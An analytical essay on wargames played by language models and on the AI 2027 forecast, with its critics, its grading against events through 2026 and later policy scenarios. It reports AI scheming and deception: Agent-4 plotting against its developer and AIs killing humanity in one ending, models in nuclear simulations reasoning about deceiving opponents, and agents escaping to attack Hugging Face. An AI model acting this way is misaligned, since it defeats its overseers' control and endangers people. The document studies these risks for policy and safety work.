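*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, free software that lets players take any action they can describe. A "control" model combines the players' plans into a story about what happens over the following month or year. Important events in a real crisis, such as a riot or a terrorist attack, often happen without any leader ordering them, so Hogan and Brennen instructed the control model to "include unexpected consequences." The weakness of this method is that the model decides which surprises are plausible and gives no reason for choosing a riot over a peace march.

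To test the software, they set up a dispute over a province between two fictional countries, each led by a model with either a dovish or a hawkish brief. They ran each combination 20 times:

| Leaders | Runs that ended in armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Two doves | 1 of 20 |
| One dove, one hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Two hawks | 14 of 20 |

The gap between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, unlike the jump to 14. That jump isn't very surprising, because the doves were told to avoid war at all costs and the hawks to pursue their aims even if this required starting one. Hogan and Brennen present it as evidence that a leader's personality affects the simulation's outcome, and they warn against trusting the raw frequencies.

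Military interest has grown since. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, published in Wargaming Weekly in October 2026, listed a tournament between American service members and AI and a conference on AI in wargaming at the Naval War College. Margo Cohen, a sceptic, wrote the same month that professional games had very rarely used models as independent players outside experiments. Models in that role have therefore had little opportunity to influence a decision.

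### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) describes simulations in which leading models were put in charge of rival nuclear powers. The models could signal one intention and then do something else, and could remember past betrayals. Payne writes in a short account, *Shall we play a game?*, that they produced about 760,000 words of reasoning, some of it about deceiving and intimidating the other side. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the simulations.

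League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected something similar when they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with AI players. At first the models set their own aims, and they held some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

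Panda and Reddie had blamed escalation on the text that models learn from, which in their view contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may be responsible instead. They don't claim to have shown this, since they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players had no set goals at first and could write any move instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which of these differences mattered.

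A few runs can still rule out some possibilities. If the true rate of nuclear use in their first version had been 95%, three peaceful runs in a row would have been almost impossible. But three peaceful runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%, so they can't show that the models were reliably peaceful. Separating the two explanations would take at least four versions, one for each combination of goals or no goals and menu or no menu, each run dozens of times on several models. That would be fairly cheap with AI players, though expensive with human ones.

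Simpler tests suggest that both explanations are partly right. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet recommended launching 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. When the prompt was in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five other models recommended launching in nearly every condition, regardless of language. The scenarios were the same across languages and models, so the game's objectives can't explain these differences. But the situation also mattered, since Sonnet's English launch rate fell to 40% where a strike was unnecessary. These were single questions with no opponent to respond, so they are a poor guide to how models would behave in a long crisis.

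*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt in the same language, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. A planner who runs one version of an AI wargame once therefore learns very little about what the model tends to do, and less about what a government would do.

### The safety case

Riedl and Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that nobody should use a wargame involving language models to inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Such a case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use, and outsiders can check it. They worry most about games in which models both play and adjudicate, because the models' language then determines both what each side attempts and what happens in the simulated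 world.

They list five ways such a game can fail. One is "decision laundering", as when officials present a choice they have already made as the finding of a neutral simulation. Another is opaque adjudication, where nobody can tell why a move succeeded. The third is "role collapse", as when a model playing a cautious Chinese general reverts to its usual voice. The fourth is escalation through adjudication, in which the umpire's rulings make a crisis worse than the players' moves did. The last is a failure of strategic imagination, when models keep to familiar stories.

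Escalation caused by an umpire's rulings is easy to overlook because each ruling can seem reasonable. Suppose a game has ten ambiguous moves, and a fair umpire would turn each into a shooting incident 2% of the time. The game would then have an 18% chance of at least one incident. If the umpire instead did so 5% of the time, the chance would be 40%. A reader could not detect this difference from a single transcript, and an instruction to include unexpected consequences could easily cause it.

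Riedl and Matlin argue that ordinary benchmarks, which score models on fixed sets of questions, can't establish that a game like this is safe. They think the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence real decisions. A game can reveal that an agent escalates, but an agent that doesn't escalate in a game may still be unsafe.

Human wargames have never had to meet this standard, although they have had several of the same failures. The controllers of Millennium Challenge restricted the red team until the ending was scripted, and the Pentagon still reported findings from the exercise. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising can't fully explain every ruling either. In one respect, a model is easier to audit than a person, since researchers can save its exact instructions, replace it with another model and run the same turn a hundred times. Researchers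 can't rerun a turn this way with a human facilitator, who would remember the last ruling.

There are still reasons to be stricter with models. A popular model's errors could affect every game that uses it, while an experienced umpire's errors affect one game. A chart of a thousand runs also looks like statistics, so officials may give it more weight than a single role-play. But the demand seems too broad if it treats all uses alike. A model that suggests plot twists for a human facilitator to accept or reject needs much less supporting evidence than one that decides whether a blockade starts a war.

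### The case for cheap runs

Running a game many times can turn up rare events. A chain of events that happens in 1% of games has about a 35% chance of appearing at least once in 43 games, the number in the Intelligence Rising study, and more than a 99% chance in 500. Human players would need over 2,000 hours to play 500 games as long as those in the study. Hogan and Brennen report that a tabletop exercise on an AI incident, which takes a small group twenty minutes or more, ran with language models in less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card.

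In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) objects that a model has no personal grudges, doesn't forget things as people do, and may break the rules to complete a task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. These are strong objections to treating a model's choices as a forecast of a president's, but they are weaker against using models to suggest possibilities that planners then examine. A planner who reads that a cyberattack on a chip factory led to a naval clash can ask whether each step could happen without believing that the model decides as an admiral would.

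Extra runs don't help, however, if the model never generates the event. Five hundred runs of one model may all produce versions of the same story, which is the failure of imagination that Riedl and Matlin describe. Using several models, languages and sets of instructions would help, and so would having people write some of the opening moves. People would also have to read the results, because a filter that discarded strange transcripts as unrealistic would remove the ones the exercise was meant to find. If a model did the filtering, it would again be deciding what is plausible.

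The frequencies need the most caution, because an event that occurs in 1% of simulated games doesn't have a 1% chance in the world. The percentage depends on the model, the instructions and the umpire. Payne thinks simulations could become a powerful tool for exploring crises if researchers can establish where models imitate human strategic reasoning and where they don't. Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* describes an earlier comparison, using a US–China game without nuclear options, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts. Until researchers repeat such comparisons with current models, planners can use the rare events as ideas but have no basis for ranking them by likelihood.

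## The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a story of about 50 pages in which AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves rapidly and become better than people at every mental task by December 2027. Five writers published it on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. The blogger Scott Alexander, another of the five, rewrote the group's material to make it more engaging.

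The Pentagon and RAND present their scenarios as test cases. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to predict the future accurately, and it describes the arrival of superintelligence by the end of the decade as "strikingly plausible". Unlike Robot Insurgency, it can therefore be wrong as a forecast.

### One year from coder to superintelligence

The online version of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows an invented American company called OpenBrain, which stands for whichever developer is ahead. In mid-2025, AI agents look impressive in demonstrations but bungle many ordinary tasks. OpenBrain builds the world's biggest data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The scenario measures this speedup with a multiplier, where 1.5 means that researchers with AI make as much progress on algorithms in a week as they would in a week and a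 half without it.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

AI 2027 estimates that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from growth in computing power. In the scenario, computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, so a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress makes overall progress only about five times faster.

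In AI 2027, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. The US retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3, which codes better than any person and reasons in strings of numbers that people can't easily read. The company announces AGI in July and sells a weaker version of the model. In August, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres.

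Meanwhile, the models become less trustworthy. OpenBrain trains them mainly to succeed at tasks, and except in the few areas where answers can be checked, the training can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-3 therefore tries to look good to the company. Agent-4, which arrives in September, has goals of its own and is willing to scheme against the company to achieve them.

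The story splits when OpenBrain finds evidence of this. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 because its Chinese rival is close behind, and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, OpenBrain builds a safer system, and a small group of people keeps control. Alexander later wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that *AI 2027* portrays the likely outcome of an uncontrolled race as "oligarchy or extinction."

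### What the authors claimed for it

AI 2027 calls its story the authors' best guess and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but also calls the story one of many possible futures. The authors thought the chapters on 2025 and 2026 were much better grounded than the rest because those chapters mostly extend existing trends. For 2027, they thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

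In November 2025 the AI 2027 authors added a note clarifying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10%, and each of the next eleven years 5%, the most likely year is 2027, but there is an even chance that the event comes after 2030. A reader who knows only the title will probably think the authors expected AGI in 2027.

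Lifland, the co-author who led much of the forecasting, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He accepted that a vaguer story would be more likely to come true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when a particular one was unlikely.

### Trends, forecasts and tabletop exercises

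The story starts from measured trends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability. The authors combined this trend with estimates of how far METR's tasks differ from real work, and set Agent-3's arrival in that month.

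A second forecast covers the months after March 2027. For each step towards superintelligence, the authors estimated how long people would need on their own, then shortened that time according to how much they expected AI to speed up the work. Other supplements cover topics such as the goals AI systems might acquire.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story one period at a time. He told Lawfare that at each point they chose what seemed the most likely continuation. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical AI work. The exercises helped because each player pursued the interests of one company or government, and so found moves that a single author would overlook. But the exercises could not show whether an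 AI like Agent-4 is possible by September 2027. The reviewers could catch mistakes, but their comments don't imply that they agreed with the scenario.

Kokotajlo also had a forecasting record. In August 2021 he published a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs, broad American limits on chip exports, and models that reason in text before answering. By the authors' own account, it also got many things wrong. One success is a reason to take a forecaster seriously, but many people have written AI scenarios, and readers tend to hear about the ones that proved accurate.

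### The flaw in the timeline model

The most technical criticism concerned the forecast of when AI would code better than any person. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the length of tasks AI can complete takes less time than the one before. Peter Johnson objected that this assumption was so strong that the starting point hardly mattered, and that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years.

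A simplified example shows why. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings would then take 40 months in total, so in this model AI can handle tasks of any length by then. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks reaches tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 27 months. An AI that starts with one-second tasks, which are 3,600 times shorter, gets there in 36 months, a delay of nine months. If every doubling took four months, the delay would be almost four years.

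In a reply to critics, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made clearer how much the result depended on it. It defended the acceleration as a real possibility that fitted recent data, and argued that sloths would show no such trend. It also said it had relied more on a second method, which adds up the gaps between benchmark tests and real engineering work.

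In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a longer critique. titotal argued that the authors had little evidence for the shape of the curve, and that a widely shared graph did not show a curve the model had produced. titotal accepted the building of rough models but objected to presenting one as rigorous research on which readers might base life decisions. Lifland accepted several corrections. In July the authors pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder by about a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. They corrected the graph in December.

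The criticism therefore weakened the model more than the scenario. Someone could still expect superhuman coders in 2027 because of METR's trend and their own judgement, but readers who had trusted the date because a mathematical model supported it had less reason to trust it than they thought.

### Bottlenecks

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, criticized the later months of the scenario. By his reading, the authors thought people alone would need about a hundred years of research to reach superintelligence, and expected AI to do it in about one. Newman invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes 95% of the work instantaneous and the other 5% takes as long as before, the research would still take five years.

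The authors endorsed an answer from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argued that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the research, so no human-speed task remains to cause a delay. He compared this to pure mathematics, where a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, would surely speed up progress more than a thousandfold.

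Unlike mathematicians, AI researchers need data centres. Greenblatt granted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could matter a great deal. He guessed that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same computing power more than a hundred times as useful, partly because the best researchers already seem about ten times better at choosing experiments than typical ones. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed researchers beyond the human range, and the scenario's account of March to December 2027 depends mainly on it.

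### Whether the whole chain is likely

Many readers object that AI 2027 is very unlikely because it needs dozens of things to happen in order. That is true of the exact story, though the conjunction effect makes it easy to forget. Its authors warn that writing out a future in detail can lead a writer to overestimate its likelihood. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answered a similar objection to the group's next scenario by pointing out that a future without any unlikely events would be even less likely.

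This is a good answer to someone who finds one event in the story odd, but it doesn't address a subtler problem with choosing the most likely continuation at every step. A stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass public unrest might each have a 30% chance. The method leaves out all three because each is unlikely on its own, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66%. All three would delay AI, so AI tends to advance faster in the story than the authors expect.

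When a reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative to AI 2027 in which several large shocks push the decisive breakthrough into the next decade, the authors replied that such shocks were part of the reason their median forecasts were later than 2027. They gave less weight to smaller disturbances. Azeem Azhar had estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15–17%. The authors replied that the computing power used for the largest models grows about fourfold a year, so a 17% setback amounts to about six weeks.

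Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected to the hopeful slowdown ending. He argued that Agent-4 would surely notice that the company had caught it, and asked why it then let the committee cut off its memory. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but bad at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He added that anyone who still thought Agent-4 would win should count the objection against the slowdown ending, since the AI does prevail in the other one.

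### Precision and persuasion

AI 2027 uses very precise figures. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, and its net approval rating in July 2027 is minus 35%. China steals the model in under two hours, taking about 4% of it from each of roughly 25 servers. Such figures can make a guess look like a calculation. The AI Futures Project admits that a scenario doesn't show readers which details its writers are sure of, because a writer can't say mid-story that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It put the uncertainty in footnotes and supplements, which fewer people read.

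AI 2027's defence is that exact claims can be publicly proven wrong. It offered bets, as well as prizes for rival scenarios. One bet pays Diego Basch $100 if AI has not reached the scenario's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and costs him $100 if it has. A vague warning about fast progress could not be tested this way. The defence works well for dates and revenues, but less well for claims about Agent-4's motives, which AI 2027 describes as speculation and which may never be clearly settled.

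Critics could also say that *AI 2027* is fiction meant to frighten people into supporting regulation, as *Slaughterbots* was. *AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and its authors wrote that they had not aimed for a particular ending. They wrote the extinction ending first, then added a second because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Still, they hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards good futures, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who expect to muddle through should consider that *AI 2027* might be what muddling through looks like. A sincere forecast can also serve a campaign, but readers can compare the forecast with what has happened since without settling the motive.

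### The record by late 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, comparing events with the story's first nine months.

| | In the story | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
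| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they judged that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The mean of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but they chose the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, and they thought abilities mattered more. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, although they admitted that at least one passage was already true on publication day.

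The narrow lead supports Max Harms's criticism that the story made one company too dominant. The AI 2027 team had replied that most industries have a leader and that a small lead would become a big one in a fast takeoff. The claim about a fast takeoff is still untested.

They then extended the scenario's timeline to match the slower pace. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and at 65% speed those months take 32, which moves the date to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the period from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This is a sensible way to use an early error to revise a forecast, provided that the events still come in the same order and the pace doesn't change.

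The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025, and in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. In April the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had moved his earlier. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that companies had about a 50% chance of automating all AI research by the end of 2028. Some critics also changed their views. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the models before publication and expected slower progress, found the story far-fetched at the time, but a year later its forecasters thought many specific predictions were "scarily close" to reality.

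The scenario's leading company ends 2026 with $55 billion in annualised revenue, a $2.5 trillion valuation, and AI that makes its algorithmic research 1.9 times as fast. In a later exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders of the scenario's predictions wrote that revenue was further ahead of the predictions than before and that valuation was now about on track.

The speed of research is harder to judge. Kokotajlo testified that AI writes almost all the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, which is less than the story's figure for early 2026. Claude does help with the rest,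 and it isn't instantaneous, so the true number could be higher or lower. But the rise from under 1% to 26% in a few months is the sort of acceleration that *AI 2027* predicted. By November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

AI agents have escaped sooner than they do in AI 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could escape and copy itself, but it does not. OpenAI's agents did escape in July 2026, when about a thousand of them attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have been pursuing a task that engineers had set, so they are a poor match for Agent-4, which schemes to protect its own goals. The claims that made the scenario famous are all about 2027, which hasn't begun.

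### Readers in government

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks. The best-known reader was Vice President JD Vance, who said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Asked whether the United States should pause if AI got out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. The White House in the story reasons similarly and keeps racing for fear of losing to China. Axios' *First look* (2026) also names Vance as a reader but reports no decision that followed.

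Kokotajlo's Senate testimony is the clearest sign of official interest. He spoke on 30 September 2026 to a subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley, and described a company of AIs whose human managers have become something like a board of directors, the role OpenBrain's staff have in the story. But the hearing took place two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which Kokotajlo cited when he warned that automated research could produce swarms hundreds of times larger. The senators had a real incident to worry about, so the invitation doesn't show what effect the scenario had by itself.

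Other influence is indirect. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) consulted the *AI 2027* team while writing its own scenarios, and the team gave talks at OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. In summer 2026, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging, but the petition followed both his group's latest scenario and the July escapes. Nobody has publicly traced a law, an order or a budget to *AI 2027*, though its influence on what officials discuss is much better documented.

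### The charge of distraction

Some critics think that stories about superintelligence draw attention from harm that AI is already doing. Biddle (2026) made this argument in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, published in The Intercept in September. Biddle cited CNN's reporting on an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report in spring 2026. It falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle complained that politicians and the press were preoccupied with rogue AI and hardly noticed.

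The complaint was aimed at the wider debate about extinction, which had flared up after the escapes and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, but it fits *AI 2027* fairly well. The scenario covers war at length, and its president worries about putting AI into military command networks. But the danger of war there comes from the race to build superintelligence, and the danger from the AIs comes from their hidden goals. In the ship case, a person was supervising an ordinary model that had made a mistake. Officials who had prepared only for Agent-4 would have watched for scheming and had no reason to check an analyst's sources.

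Biddle's account also depends on a chain of events. The model's mistake could have led to human extinction only if the Americans had boarded the ship, China had fought back, the fighting had grown into a nuclear war, and the war had killed everyone. Each step is possible, as are the steps in *AI 2027*, but the ship case has the advantage that its first step really happened. By late 2026, the escapes, which Biddle compared to a missile veering off course, had happened too.

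Biddle offers the contrast in coverage as evidence that one worry crowds out another. The contrast shows that the ship got little attention, but not that it would have got more if people had ignored rogue AI. Some measures help with both dangers, such as requiring a person to check the original evidence before acting on an AI's report. That rule would have caught the false intelligence, and it would make it harder for a scheming AI to deceive officials.

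### Scenario scrutiny

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in autumn 2025, proposes that anyone with a plan for AI test it by writing a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own interests. Being unable to write such a scenario is a serious warning about the plan, but writing one shows only that the plan has passed a minimum test.

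The post gives examples of weaknesses the test can expose. "Beat China to AGI" is incomplete as a strategy because it leaves out what the winner would do in the year before China catches up. Retraining programmes have helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but they depend on there being other jobs, which a general AI could also learn. Making developers legally liable for harm does little in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain must choose between using an untrustworthy Agent-4 and losing its lead to China before any court could rule.

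The authors concede that liability would do better in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The result therefore depends on the background story, and whoever chooses it can decide which policies fail. For modest proposals, they suggest finding a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how far that scenario departs from what you would ordinarily expect. An opponent of the policy should probably answer that question, since its supporters will be quick to excuse unlikely assumptions.

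The test changed the group's own plans. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause, the group realised that neither country could verify that the other had paused without technology that didn't exist. They revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and gave this research a higher priority in their recommendations.

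### The policy scenario

The scenario they were drafting, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out on 9 July 2026. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the two governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the AI chip supply, track down existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at about the level of the best human minds and use it to work on making more powerful systems safe.

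Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains its unusual standard of plausibility: America makes only wise choices because the authors decided that it would, while everyone else has to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The authors estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of chips, and assume that China hides the rest and trains a dangerous military AI on them. They calculate that this would take China more than ten years, which gives the plan a deadline. The method works best here, because the authors take an opponent's cheating seriously and work out its consequences.

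*AI 2040* recommends a plan, so it makes sense for its story to assume that the United States adopts it, even though it is hard to imagine Congress doing so. A story in which the United States refuses would not show whether the plan would work. A politician deciding whether to spend effort on the plan also needs to know whether the United States would adopt it, and *AI 2040* is much less useful for that.

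Within a month, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China is made. He told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first, because voters want it anyway and because China would be more likely to join a system that already existed. On 5 August his group published proposals for domestic regulation. They had not caught the problem when scrutinizing their own story before its publication, although the story gave them something definite to correct.

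### One path or five futures

CFG published a different kind of scenario in 2025. *The future of AI* presents five futures drawn from the filtered combinations of yes-or-no questions described earlier, chosen "not only for plausibility" but also to be diverse and thought-provoking. In Plateau, progress stalls, and in Big AI, a few companies dominate. Arms Race and Diplomacy concern relations between the great powers, and in Takeoff, AI automates its own improvement. Each future has two endings. CFG's planners had read Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and admired its detail, but they wanted policymakers to test plans against several worlds.

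The main weakness of a single scenario is that its users may prepare for only one future, and a set of scenarios protects against this. *AI 2027* covers one cause of disaster thoroughly, but a government that planned only for it would be poorly prepared if progress stalled or if criminals caused the worst harm. The AI Futures Project agrees that anchoring on one story is perhaps the biggest risk of its method. It therefore gives its scenarios different starting assumptions, with superintelligence due in 2027 in one and 2030 in the other.

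A set of scenarios is harder to score. In Plateau, developers run short of good data, investors lose interest, and AI abilities level off by late 2026. That has plainly not happened, but CFG never called Plateau the most likely future, so the miss isn't an error in the way that Kokotajlo and Lifland's software test score was. Readers can't learn much about CFG's judgement from it, whereas they can adjust *AI 2027* by 65% and keep using it.

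Scenario sets also need updating, because a future that was reasonable in April 2025 can become a distraction eighteen months later. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science wrote a set of scenarios for 2030, but the technology had moved on by the time it published them in April 2025, so it issued a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses its five futures to identify twenty policy options for Europe, and warns that betting heavily on one outcome would leave governments unprepared for the others. This is good advice for inexpensive measures, but it can mislead officials who simply count the futures in which a measure helps. Suppose one measure prevents a single unit of harm in all five futures, and another prevents 20 units in Takeoff and none elsewhere. The second prevents more harm on average if Takeoff has more than a 5% chance, even though the first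 helps in more futures. To choose between them, officials need a rough probability for Takeoff, and a forecast like Kokotajlo's, despite its errors, at least gives them a number to debate.
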